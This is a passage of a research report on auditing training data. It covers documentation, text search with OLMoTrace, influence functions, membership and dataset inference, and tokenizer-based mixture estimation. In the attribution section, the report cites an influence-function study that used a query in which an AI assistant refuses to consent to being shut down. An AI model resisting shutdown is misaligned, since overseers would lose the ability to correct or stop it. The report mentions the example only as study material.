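Finally, whether a model causes harm depends on what people use it for. Gadhia and colleagues found that when the prompt stated the character's gender, post-training made stories about men considerably more varied but had much less effect on stories about women. This difference largely disappeared when the model chose the gender, so the measured bias depended on the prompt even though the model and data were the same. *StereoTales* (2026) found harmful stereotypes in the open-ended writing of models from many providers, and these stereotypes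 varied with the language of the prompt. A hospital could not use any of these results to determine whether a recruitment tool ranks male and female nurses fairly. It would need to test the finished model on that task.

### Does disclosure make developers accountable?

Even if documentation can't predict fairness, it might help people hold developers responsible for their choices. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) doubts that the current kind of disclosure does this. He argues that a list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why it is there or how anyone could contest it. The developer's reasons determine whose text gets in, whose interests the developer protects and who bears the harm.

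Orr also objects to how developers write the documents. They build datasets through repeated, improvised decisions, then describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers cannot see that there were alternatives. He gives web crawlers as an example. Outsiders don't know how the leading companies' crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first, although research shows that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. He therefore expects little from making the present disclosures more detailed.

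C4's word list supports his argument. Its makers wanted to remove offensive language, but the list came from a search engine's suggestion feature, and a word that is unwelcome as a suggestion may be necessary on a page about medicine or same-sex marriage. Someone who knows where the list came from can object to the choice of list as well as to its results. Gururangan and colleagues likewise ask developers to explain why they chose their sources, even if the reason is only that the text was available or that it worked. Longpre and colleagues found that developers who name their filtering procedures rarely explain why they chose them or what effect the procedures had.

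But Orr underrates what people can do with detailed contents. Dodge and colleagues calculated the removal rates for each dialect by comparing two versions of a corpus, without needing anyone's reasons. Reasons are also harder to check than counts. "We wanted well-written text" could be an honest explanation of GPT-3's quality filter without revealing that the filter gave wealthy districts higher scores, which the developers may not have known. An explanation is most useful alongside a measurement of what the filter removed.

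In its notice on the public summary, the European Commission argues that even general information about training data can help researchers evaluate a model's limitations and the risks that come from its data. This is plausible when a summary names a public dataset. If a provider names C4, an outsider can look up the existing audit, ask whether the provider used the version filtered with the word list, and test the model on African American English. Hohensinner and colleagues add that provenance records could help distinguish bias caused by the data from bias caused by the model's design or training. The differences between seeds show how hard this would be, but nobody could attempt it without some record of the data.

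Accurate but coarse disclosure is less helpful when it hides a large difference in quantity. The multilingual version of C4 covers 101 languages, but according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, it has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, or one for every 4.5 million in English. If a provider listed Javanese without an amount, speakers of the language would have grounds to ask how much of it the model was trained on, but the provider would have no duty to answer. The AI Office can demand answers about a model's training data, so a coarse summary is more useful to it than to those speakers.

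## Can documentation of the data explain why a model behaves as it does?

Even a complete public record of the training data would not explain why a model gave a particular answer. Suppose a language model continues the words "The nurse finished" with "her shift", and gives "her" nine times the probability of "his". Someone who asks why may want to know:

- what text the model could have learned this preference from
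- which training examples pushed it towards "her"
- what calculation inside the model turned the prompt into that preference

Written documentation can only identify possible sources of a model's behaviour. If a datasheet lists romance novels and hospital newsletters, the model could have learned a preference from either, but the datasheet can't show whether the novels made any difference. Even with the full set of examples from one stage of OLMo 3's post-training, Gadhia and colleagues could not explain the shift towards women in the model's stories.

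### Searching the training text

A researcher who has the corpus itself can search it for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For one version of OLMo 2, the tool covers the data from every stage of training, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading that much text for each phrase would take far too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the corpus, in dictionary order of the text that begins there. All the places where "the nurse finished her shift" occurs are therefore next to each other. A program can open the list in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeat. It needs only about 42 steps to search 4.6 trillion entries.

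The sorting also helps when only part of a passage matches. For each word in the model's response, the tool looks up the text from that word to the end of the response. The corpus rarely contains all of that text, but the entry with the longest match must be directly before or after the place where the full text would be in the sorted order. One lookup per word is therefore enough to find the longest match starting at that word, and the tool runs these lookups in parallel.

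It then discards matches that lie inside longer ones or run past the end of a sentence. It keeps the remaining spans whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. For each span, it retrieves up to ten documents, and it ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the prompt and response. The user sees the response with the matching spans highlighted, and a list of documents, most with a web address. The process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

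*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, gives an example of a tool that matches spans of a model's output to text in its training corpus. In a short biography of Celine Dion written by a model, one matching span is "Her career took off when she won the 1988", and the next begins with "Eurovision". Since the tool looks for the longest match, no document in the corpus contains the first span followed by "Eurovision", so the model could not have copied the whole sentence from any one document.

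Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the retrieved documents as causes of the output. A model might write "finished her shift" because of thousands of similar sentences, in which case it would have written the phrase without the ten documents on the screen. The tool also searches only for what the model wrote, so it would not show documents containing "finished his shift". A researcher could count both phrases in the index, but that would be another co-occurrence count, with the limits already described.

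Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens. In snippets of more than 15, the new names broke the code into short pieces that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Stereotypes depend even less on exact wording, because a model can learn to associate nurses with women from sentences that have no phrase in common.

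### How influence functions work

Influence functions estimate how much each training example changed the probability of an output, whether or not the two share any words. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and researchers first applied them to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula in this form:

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

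Here *z* is a training example, and *q* is the query, which consists of a prompt and the output to be explained. L is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability.

- **∇L(*q*)**, the query gradient, has one number for each of the model's parameters. It gives the change in the loss on the query if that parameter increased slightly.
- **∇L(*z*)**, the training gradient, gives the same information for the training example. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a change that makes the training example more probable also makes the output more probable.
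- **H**, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to changes that would quickly make the model worse on the rest of the data.

A positive score means the example made the output more probable. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated increase in loss from retraining the model without *z*.

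To see why the Hessian matters, suppose a model has two parameters, the query gradient is (2, 1), and the loss curves four times as sharply for the first parameter as for the second.

| Training example | Gradient | Score without the Hessian | Score with the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 | 2×1/4 + 1×3/1 = 3.5 |
| B | (3, 0) | 2×3 + 1×0 = 6 | 2×3/4 + 1×0/1 = 1.5 |

A has the higher score once the Hessian is included, because B affects the output only through the first parameter, which the other training data strongly constrain. Without the Hessian, B would appear more influential.

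For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent of each other and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which also compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. The crudest methods leave out the Hessian, as in the third column of the table.

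The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. In practice, developers stop earlier, and many settings of the parameters may fit the data equally well. Researchers adjust the Hessian so that they can still calculate a score. Grosse and colleagues explain that this score estimates the effect of a small change to the finished model, which can differ from the effect of retraining without the example.

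### Attribution in large models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts, including one about bishops in the American colonies, shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little else to do with it. For the largest model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Influence was usually spread over many texts, which suggests that typical behaviour does not come from memorising a few of them.

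The study is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers could search only a fraction of the corpus, and they used only some of the model's parameters to calculate influence. They also calculated it for pre-trained models, although the assistant that wrote the reply had been fine-tuned. This is a serious gap for bias, because post-training can reverse the direction of a gender imbalance.

Chang and colleagues searched all 160 billion tokens used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that the texts that state a fact are often not the ones that most increase the model's probability of stating it. Ordinary keyword ranking was better at finding statements of the fact, while TrackStar, their method for estimating influence, was better at finding influential texts. Many of those texts only reinforced general expectations about names or types of relation. The documents that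 contain a stereotype may therefore not be the ones the model learned it from.

Retraining such a large model to check the results was not feasible, so the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on each retrieved text and measured how much the answer's probability changed. This is reasonable evidence of how the text affects the finished model, but weaker evidence of how it affected the model during the original training.

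### How accurate is attribution?

A stricter test removes many random subsets of the training data, retrains the model without each subset, and compares the actual changes with those the method predicted. The result is a rank correlation, where 1 means the method ranked the changes perfectly and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Attribution for fine-tuning can be almost perfect by this test. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every step of training to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would alter the final output, without approximating the Hessian. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the examples used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, the method's predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.97. EK-FAC and TRAK, another established method, did no better than guessing.

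Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing data from one specific training run, with the same starting numbers and order of examples, and becomes less accurate as more data is removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by measuring combinations of outputs, but loses much of the accuracy.

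Results for pre-training are much weaker. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) trained small models on subsets of a 10-billion-token pool of web text and tried to predict the models' performance on five sets of questions. They argue that older methods do poorly partly because they score each example separately and add up the scores. If two documents contain the same stereotype, removing both could change the model a great deal even though removing either one alone may change nothing. Their method allows for this overlap.

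| Study | Training stage | Model size | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Fine-tuning | 2 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues, full method | Fine-tuning | 92 million | 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues, 100 passes for 500 outputs | Fine-tuning | 92 million | 0.55 |
| Chen and colleagues, 50 passes for 500 outputs | Fine-tuning | 92 million | 0.39 |
| Min and colleagues | Pre-training | 50 million | 0.36 |
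| Best older method tested by Min and colleagues | Pre-training | 50 million | 0.17 |

Inherited bias comes from pre-training, where the best correlation in the table is 0.36 and the models are tiny by commercial standards.

Predicting the effect of random removals is also different from identifying the examples behind one behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions can identify those examples. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and retrained small models to find which answers depended on those sentences. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences among the ten most influential for those answers. With the largest set of web and book text, up to 86% of the top ten were correct for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 35% were correct for facts.

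The figure was only 30% for sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", where the model must choose between "himself" and "herself". Of the patterns tested, this is the closest to the choice of pronoun for the nurse. Many of the apparent errors were still relevant, though. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" also helps a model learn that "boy" goes with male pronouns.

Tracing a fact to its training documents is harder when many documents contain it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each one from. When each fact appeared in one document, the attribution method TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50, TRAK found fewer than 10% of those documents, and the success rate of another method,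 EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the scoring. The score includes every token in a document, which can obscure the effect of the few that contain the fact. The usual loss also multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the token, so a token predicted with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its weight. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the success rate by 35 to 72 percentage points. This matters for bias because a common stereotype appears in far more than 50 documents and the model may have learned it very confidently.

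### Tracing a biased completion

Suppose a researcher wants to explain why a fully open model prefers "her" after "The nurse finished". The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow the published methods.

A text search finds the exact phrase "The nurse finished her shift" in 40 documents, 25 of them romance novels. These documents are possible sources, and the provenance record can show who wrote them and where the provider got them.

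To measure influence, the researcher scores each training example once for the sentence with "her" and once for the same sentence with "his", then subtracts the second score from the first. Without this subtraction, the list could consist mostly of texts about nurses or shifts in general. Sindlinger and colleagues found such a contrast essential for "himself" and "herself". The 10,000 highest-scoring sentences include only three of the 40 matches. Many of the other high-scoring sentences are about secretaries and midwives and don't mention nurses.

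To test whether these sentences contributed to the preference, the researcher removes them and retrains the model from scratch. The researcher also trains comparison models, removing instead 10,000 random sentences of similar length from the same sources. Each version needs several runs with different seeds. If "her" falls from nine times as probable as "his" to five times, while the comparison models stay near nine, the selected sentences helped cause the preference.

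In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to study grammar, with models of 67 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing the most influential indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

If the preference for "her" stays the same, the influence scores may have been wrong, or the remaining text may teach the same association. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, from a Wikipedia corpus. The retrained model still answered correctly on about three in five of the facts that the original had learned.

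Deleting examples can also be a poor way to change behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected influential fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, aiming to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better, and better than rewriting the answers in random ones. In the nurse example, changing "her" to "his" in half of the selected sentences could reduce the preference, but would not prove that those sentences had caused it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that influenced a model most in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

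Some researchers have used attribution on problems close to social bias. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions to reduce toxic output. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses them to find examples in preference data that are biased towards long or flattering answers. Detection worked better when the researchers measured influence on answers chosen for the bias in question, such as concise answers for length bias. Anyone tracing gender bias would probably need sentences chosen for that bias. Hohensinner and colleagues hope that developers will eventually trace a detected bias to parts of the data, label those parts and use the labels in the next training run.

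None of these steps would show how the model calculates its preference. *BiasEdit* (2025) examines this for gender and race bias in a version of GPT-2 by measuring how strongly the internal signals at each layer and word are associated with that bias. The associations were already strong in the lower layers, which process the text first. A similar study of the nurse sentence might show that the preference forms as soon as the model processes the word "nurse", but it would not identify the documents from which the model learned that preference.

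### What access each method requires

| Method | What it requires | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documentation | The published record | Possible sources |
| Text search | The full training text and an index | Exact matches |
| Influence functions | The model's parameters and the training examples | The estimated effect of each example |
| MAGIC | The training data, code, settings and order of examples, with the means to repeat the run | A more accurate estimate for that run |
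| Removal and retraining | The training data, code and enough computing power | The actual effect of removing the examples |
| Tracing the computation | The model's parameters | Where in the model the bias appears |

Most deployers of closed models have only the documentation to explain a model's behavior, because they access the model through the provider's server and have neither its parameters nor its training corpus. They can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data, but a positive result would not show that the text influenced a particular answer.

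A deployer that downloads an open-weight model gets the parameters, which are enough to study the model's computation. If it also fine-tunes the model, it can attribute changes to its own fine-tuning data, as Ilyas and Engstrom did with Gemma. It still cannot trace a bias that was there before fine-tuning, because that requires the provider's pre-training data. Fully open models make every method in the table possible in principle, but a hospital choosing a recruitment tool is unlikely to have the money or staff to retrain one.

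A provider could offer text search without publishing its corpus. Liu and colleagues point out that their tool works for any model if the company running it has the full training data. They also warn that the tool makes copyrighted, personal and toxic text in the data easier to find, so a provider worried about lawsuits has a reason not to offer it.

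## How can a deployer test claims about training data from outside?

Deployers that cannot see a model's training data can still catch some false statements about it. The model might reproduce a page that the provider says was left out, or describe events from after the provider's stated cutoff date for collecting text. Confirming that a statement is true is much harder. The tests a deployer can run depend on whether it has only the provider's documents or can also prompt the model, read its output probabilities, or examine its tokenizer or parameters.

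### Comparing the documents

A provider may describe the same model in an EU summary, on a California page and in a system card. A deployer can compare these descriptions on model version, collection dates, named datasets, licensed and user data, and sources of synthetic text.

Two disclosures can differ without contradicting each other. OpenAI's California page covers all its generative systems, so a source listed there may belong to a model other than GPT-6 Astra, but every source in the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra should fit the page. If a system card gives a knowledge cutoff later than the last collection date in the EU summary, the two conflict, because the summary covers all stages of training. An earlier cutoff is compatible with the summary, since the provider may have added the newest text only in post-training.

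If a company's documents really contradict each other, at least one is wrong or out of date, and the deployer can ask the company a precise question about the discrepancy. Agreement between the documents is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the same company wrote them all and may have copied one from another. Deployers should also save dated copies, since providers can edit their web pages.

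If a provider names the public datasets it used, a deployer can look up where those came from. This is tedious by hand, because datasets often reuse older ones and the reuse is described across scattered papers, blog posts and repository notes. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, automated this tracing for post-training datasets. Their system uses language models to read each dataset's documentation and pick out the datasets it was built from, ignoring those mentioned only for comparison. It discards impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset supposedly made from it, and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. It then repeats the process for each source it finds.

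Starting from 83 popular datasets, the system found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Some had inherited test questions without their creators' knowledge. The mathematics dataset Caco-1.3M, for example, got 1,672 of the 4,406 questions in the Omni-Math benchmark from two datasets its creators had reused. A deployer could look in the same way for questions from a bias test such as BBQ that reached a model's post-training data through reused datasets. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot recover a source that a dataset's creators forgot to mention or chose to hide.

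### Asking about dates

A deployer can test a claimed collection date by asking the model about later events. If a provider reports that it collected nothing after March, the deployer can turn off web search and ask about 20 unpredictable events from each month between January and August, such as the scores of minor football matches. It can also ask an older model the same questions to see how many answers are right by luck, since the older model can only guess. If the newer model does far better than the older one on events from June, it has almost certainly learned from text written in June or later.

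The reverse inference, from a model's ignorance of March to a cutoff before March, is much weaker, because few pages about March may have existed when the provider collected its data. Sources can also have different end dates. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that a provider might have collected one newspaper's website a year before the official cutoff, and that OpenAI has acknowledged using some data from after its official cutoffs. Before calling a stated cutoff false, a deployer should therefore check whether the provider presented it as a firm limit.

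### Getting the model to recite a text

In verbatim extraction, a tester tries to make a model reproduce a particular text, for example by giving it the opening words of the Lagos midwife's blog post and checking whether it continues with her next three sentences. The longer and less predictable the match, the harder it is to explain by chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest a match of about 50 tokens, from a prompt that is short or looks random, so that the model cannot copy the answer from the prompt.

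A match like this is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but it does not disprove a provider's claim that it respected the midwife's opt-out, since the text may have come from a site that copied her post.

Testers also have to distinguish reproducing a text from describing it. Some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence. Zhang and colleagues object that a model could learn to do this from Wikipedia and reviews, without training on the books.

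If extraction fails, the deployer has learned very little, because a model can train on a page without memorising it, and a provider can block long quotations in the model's output.

### The loss test and its false alarms

Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data without any recitation. Its simplest version uses the model's loss on that text:

L(*x*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

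Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gives each token based on the ones before it. The test classes the text as a "member" of the training data if L is below a chosen threshold. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is (1 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.25, so a test with a threshold of 1.5 would class the phrase as a member. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains that training reduces the loss on the training examples, so texts with a low loss are more likely on average to be among them.

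Predictable text also has a low loss, whether or not the model has seen it. "Thank you for your help" would probably pass the test even in an email the model had never seen. Other versions of the test try to correct for this. Some subtract the loss that a different model gives the same text, and one, called Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens.

All of these tests sometimes flag text that was not in the training data, and the more such text they are run on, the more of these errors they make. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) cites a test that, on a set of scientific papers, flagged 2.5% of those that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. Suppose a publisher uses it on 20,000 articles, of which 200 were in the training data. At those rates, it would correctly flag 5 of the 200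 and wrongly flag 198 of the other 19,800.

| Articles in the training data | Share of members the test catches | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 20,000 | 2.5% | 5 | 198 | 2.5% |
| 200 of 20,000 | 100% | 200 | 198 | 50% |
| 10,000 of 20,000 | 2.5% | 250 | 100 | 71% |

In the first row, 39 of every 40 accusations are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 1%. When members are this rare, about half the accusations would be wrong even if the test caught every member. Research papers usually report results for equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the last row, which makes an accusation look far more reliable than it would be for this publisher.

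### Why early successes did not last

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) checked five membership tests that had seemed to work well on large language models when first published. They used the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. They measured each test's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They tried seven kinds of text, and no test reached 0.6 on any of them except computer code.

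The earlier results had depended on how researchers chose the non-members. They often used text written after the model was trained, to be sure the model had not seen it. When Duan and colleagues compared member and non-member Wikipedia articles from the same period, the best test scored 0.579 on the largest model. When they replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 or later, it scored 0.796. The newer articles were harder for the model to predict because they covered new events and used new terms, so the test was mostly detecting the articles' age.

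In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues took old Wikipedia articles that the Pile's creators had kept out of the training data and compared them with new ones. The Pythia models had trained on neither group, yet Min-K% separated them with an AUC of about 0.7, wrongly treating the old articles as training data.

Das and colleagues tried to identify members without using the model. On a popular test set called WikiMIA, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published method identified 43.2% of the members, while a simple classifier that used only the words in the articles identified 94.7%. Similar classifiers beat the best published result on all eight test sets the team examined, including one whose members and non-members were only a month apart. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, also found strong differences between members and non-members in every test set that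 researchers had assembled after a model's release.

Two features of pre-training help explain the poor results on fair comparisons. A model usually processes most of its text only about once, among billions of other passages, so one passage leaves little trace. And text outside the corpus often resembles text inside it. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles and scientific papers also occurred in the training data. Small changes can also hide real members. When the researchers replaced one token in each member text with a random one, a test calibrated to flag 10% of non-members flagged less than 1% of the altered texts.

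Stronger tests exist, but they are expensive. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models to learn how a model behaves when a given text is in its training data and when it is not. The method beat random guessing on models with up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, where 0.5 is chance. Few deployers could afford to train reference models for a commercial system, and they would not know the provider's data or methods well enough to imitate them.

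### What a proof would require

Zhang and colleagues argue that better tests would not solve the problem. To show that a provider used an article, a publisher has to show that the model would be very unlikely to behave as it does if the article had not been in the training data. Testing this directly would require retraining the model many times without the article, which no outsider can do. The publisher has to compare the article with something else instead, which can give a misleading result.

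Newer articles are a poor comparison because they differ in age from the article being tested. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they can support claims only about the last weeks of collection, when the provider may have already stopped collecting from that publisher. Comparing the article with the publisher's own unpublished drafts is also imperfect, because finished articles differ from drafts and other web pages may quote or discuss an article once it is published.

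Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last point with Harry Potter. In their example, J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne. A test based on this difference would wrongly indicate that the provider had trained on the books.

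Their argument is convincing as a standard for court. A deployer deciding what to ask a provider can act on weaker evidence, but it still can't tell how seriously to take a positive result unless it knows how often the test gives false alarms.

### Testing a whole collection

One reply is to test many texts together. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference does work on language models, but only with multiple documents. A signal too faint to detect in one paragraph may be detectable across a thousand.

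Maini and colleagues call their version "dataset inference." Suppose a novelist suspects that a provider trained on her books, and she has unpublished drafts that the provider could not have obtained.

1. An independent examiner divides both the published passages and the drafts into two halves.
2. The examiner calculates 52 different membership scores for every passage in the first halves.
3. A simple statistical model learns which combination of scores best separates published passages from drafts.
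4. The examiner applies that combination to the second halves and tests whether the two groups differ.

The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the provider had not trained on the published passages. Maini and colleagues tried the method on the largest Pythia model with 20 parts of the Pile. It detected the training data in all 20, with p-values below 0.1 and often far lower. It gave no false alarms when they compared two sets of unseen text. A thousand passages were enough for every part, and about a hundred were enough for more than half.

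These results are much better than those for single texts, but both groups in the experiment came from a random split of the same collection, unlike a novelist's drafts and finished chapters. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* that even a random split can fail. They shuffled one blogger's posts, trained a model on some of them, and tested whether it had trained on a second group, using a third for comparison. The model had trained on neither, but the test wrongly indicated that it had trained on the second group, with a p-value of 0.002 or less each time. Each post had its own subject and vocabulary, so the two groups differed slightly by chance.

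Zhao and colleagues propose generating the comparison text with a language model. They train the model on half of the author's text to complete her passages, then use it to write alternative endings for passages in the other half. Since generated text also differs from real text, they train two classifiers to tell them apart, one using only the words and the other also using the suspect model's membership scores. If the scores improve the classification, the suspect model was probably trained on the real text. They report high detection rates and few false alarms on collections ranging from a single author's blog to Wikipedia.

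Most of these methods need the model's probabilities, which a provider may not release. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that works without them if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model. The tester fine-tunes it on part of a collection and measures how much its answers change on the rest. The change is larger if the collection was in the original training data. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes another method that needs only the model's output but does not work if the provider used less than half of the collection.

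For most deployers, the main difficulty is finding comparable text that the model did not train on. A hospital that had kept some of its staff newsletters private could test whether a model had trained on the others. It could not easily run the same test for the bias benchmark BBQ unless the benchmark's creators had held back some of their questions.

### Planting a marker in advance

A website owner can avoid the comparison problem by hiding a random nine-digit number in a page's code before the next crawl. After the model's release, the tester calculates the model's loss on that number and on 9,999 other random ones, then ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If the model was not trained on the hidden number, all 10,000 are equally likely to rank first, so the hidden one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. In general, if the test counts any place in the top *k* of *N* numbers as evidence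 of training, its false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*.

This is the main method Zhang and colleagues recommend, because the error rate comes from the owner's random choice and can be calculated without knowing the provider's data. The number must be useless to human readers, so that nobody discusses it elsewhere. If another site copies the whole page, it copies the number too, so a positive result would not show that the provider's crawler had ignored the owner's opt-out.

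A negative result is inconclusive because the provider's extraction software might have deleted the hidden number, or the number might have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorize it. A deployer also can't use planted markers to test for text that the provider has already collected.

Watermarks spread the signal through the wording instead. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the publisher slightly favours green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will favour them too. Zhang and colleagues describe a passage with 28 green tokens where a human writer would be expected to use about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They report that detection works when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. But 5% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 750 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper could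 supply, so the figure is more relevant to fine-tuning than to pre-training.

### Estimating the data mixture from the tokenizer

The tokenizer can reveal the proportions that the EU summary omits. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text. The program starts with single bytes and merges the most common adjacent pair into a new token. It then recounts the pairs and repeats this, usually tens of thousands of times. The order of the merges depends on the sample's contents.

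Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, work backwards from that order. Suppose a tokenizer's sample contained only English and computer code, and these are the counts of three pairs per 10,000 characters:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 5 |
| semicolon and new line | 0 | 20 |
| "i" and "n" | 16 | 8 |

If the tokenizer merged "th" first, "th" must have been at least as common in the sample as a semicolon followed by a new line. If *e* is the share of English, then 30*e* + 5(1 − *e*) ≥ 20(1 − *e*), so English made up at least 33%. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon and new line next, ahead of "in", then 20(1 − *e*) ≥ 16*e* + 8(1 − *e*), so English made up at most 43%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. Because outsiders don't have the provider's exact text, the method selects the proportions that violate these conditions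 least.

The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points on tokenizers with known mixtures of five languages. It was about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, because their vocabularies overlap. Dialects of English would probably be hard to separate for the same reason. Accuracy also falls if the tester's samples differ from the provider's. In an experiment with ten languages, using Wikipedia to estimate the shares of web text raised the typical error from under 0.02 points to 1.7.

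Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, up from 3.2% for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that 63% of the text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code. OpenAI had not published these proportions. A provider can train the model itself on a different mixture from its tokenizer, however. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, while the estimate from the tokenizer was 23.1%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta gave the tokenizer extra books because books use more standard vocabulary. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the provider for an explanation, but it does not prove that the provider's claim is false.

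The method also needs the ordered list of merges. Providers of closed models often publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs, but Anthropic kept Claude 3's tokenizer private. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) notes that the vocabulary alone contains less information than the merge list and is harder to exploit.

### Finding a website in the tokenizer

A tokenizer's vocabulary can contain traces of particular sources. OpenAI's tokenizers include the token "davidjl", which *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to a Reddit user. Unlike a common word, a rare string gets its own token only if it appears often enough in the sample used to train the tokenizer. A rare token that appears mostly on one website is therefore a sign that the sample included that website.

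Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, use a provider's tokenizer vocabulary to test whether a website was in the sample used to train the tokenizer. They train 8 to 20 tokenizers on similar text to learn which tokens are rare, then measure how much of the website's text consists of rare tokens in the provider's vocabulary. They compare this share with what they would expect if the site had not been in the sample. On 4,133 websites from C4, the test had an AUC of 0.750 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.875 for one of 200,000. With the larger vocabulary, it identified 36.8% of the sites in the sample at a false-positive rate of 1%.

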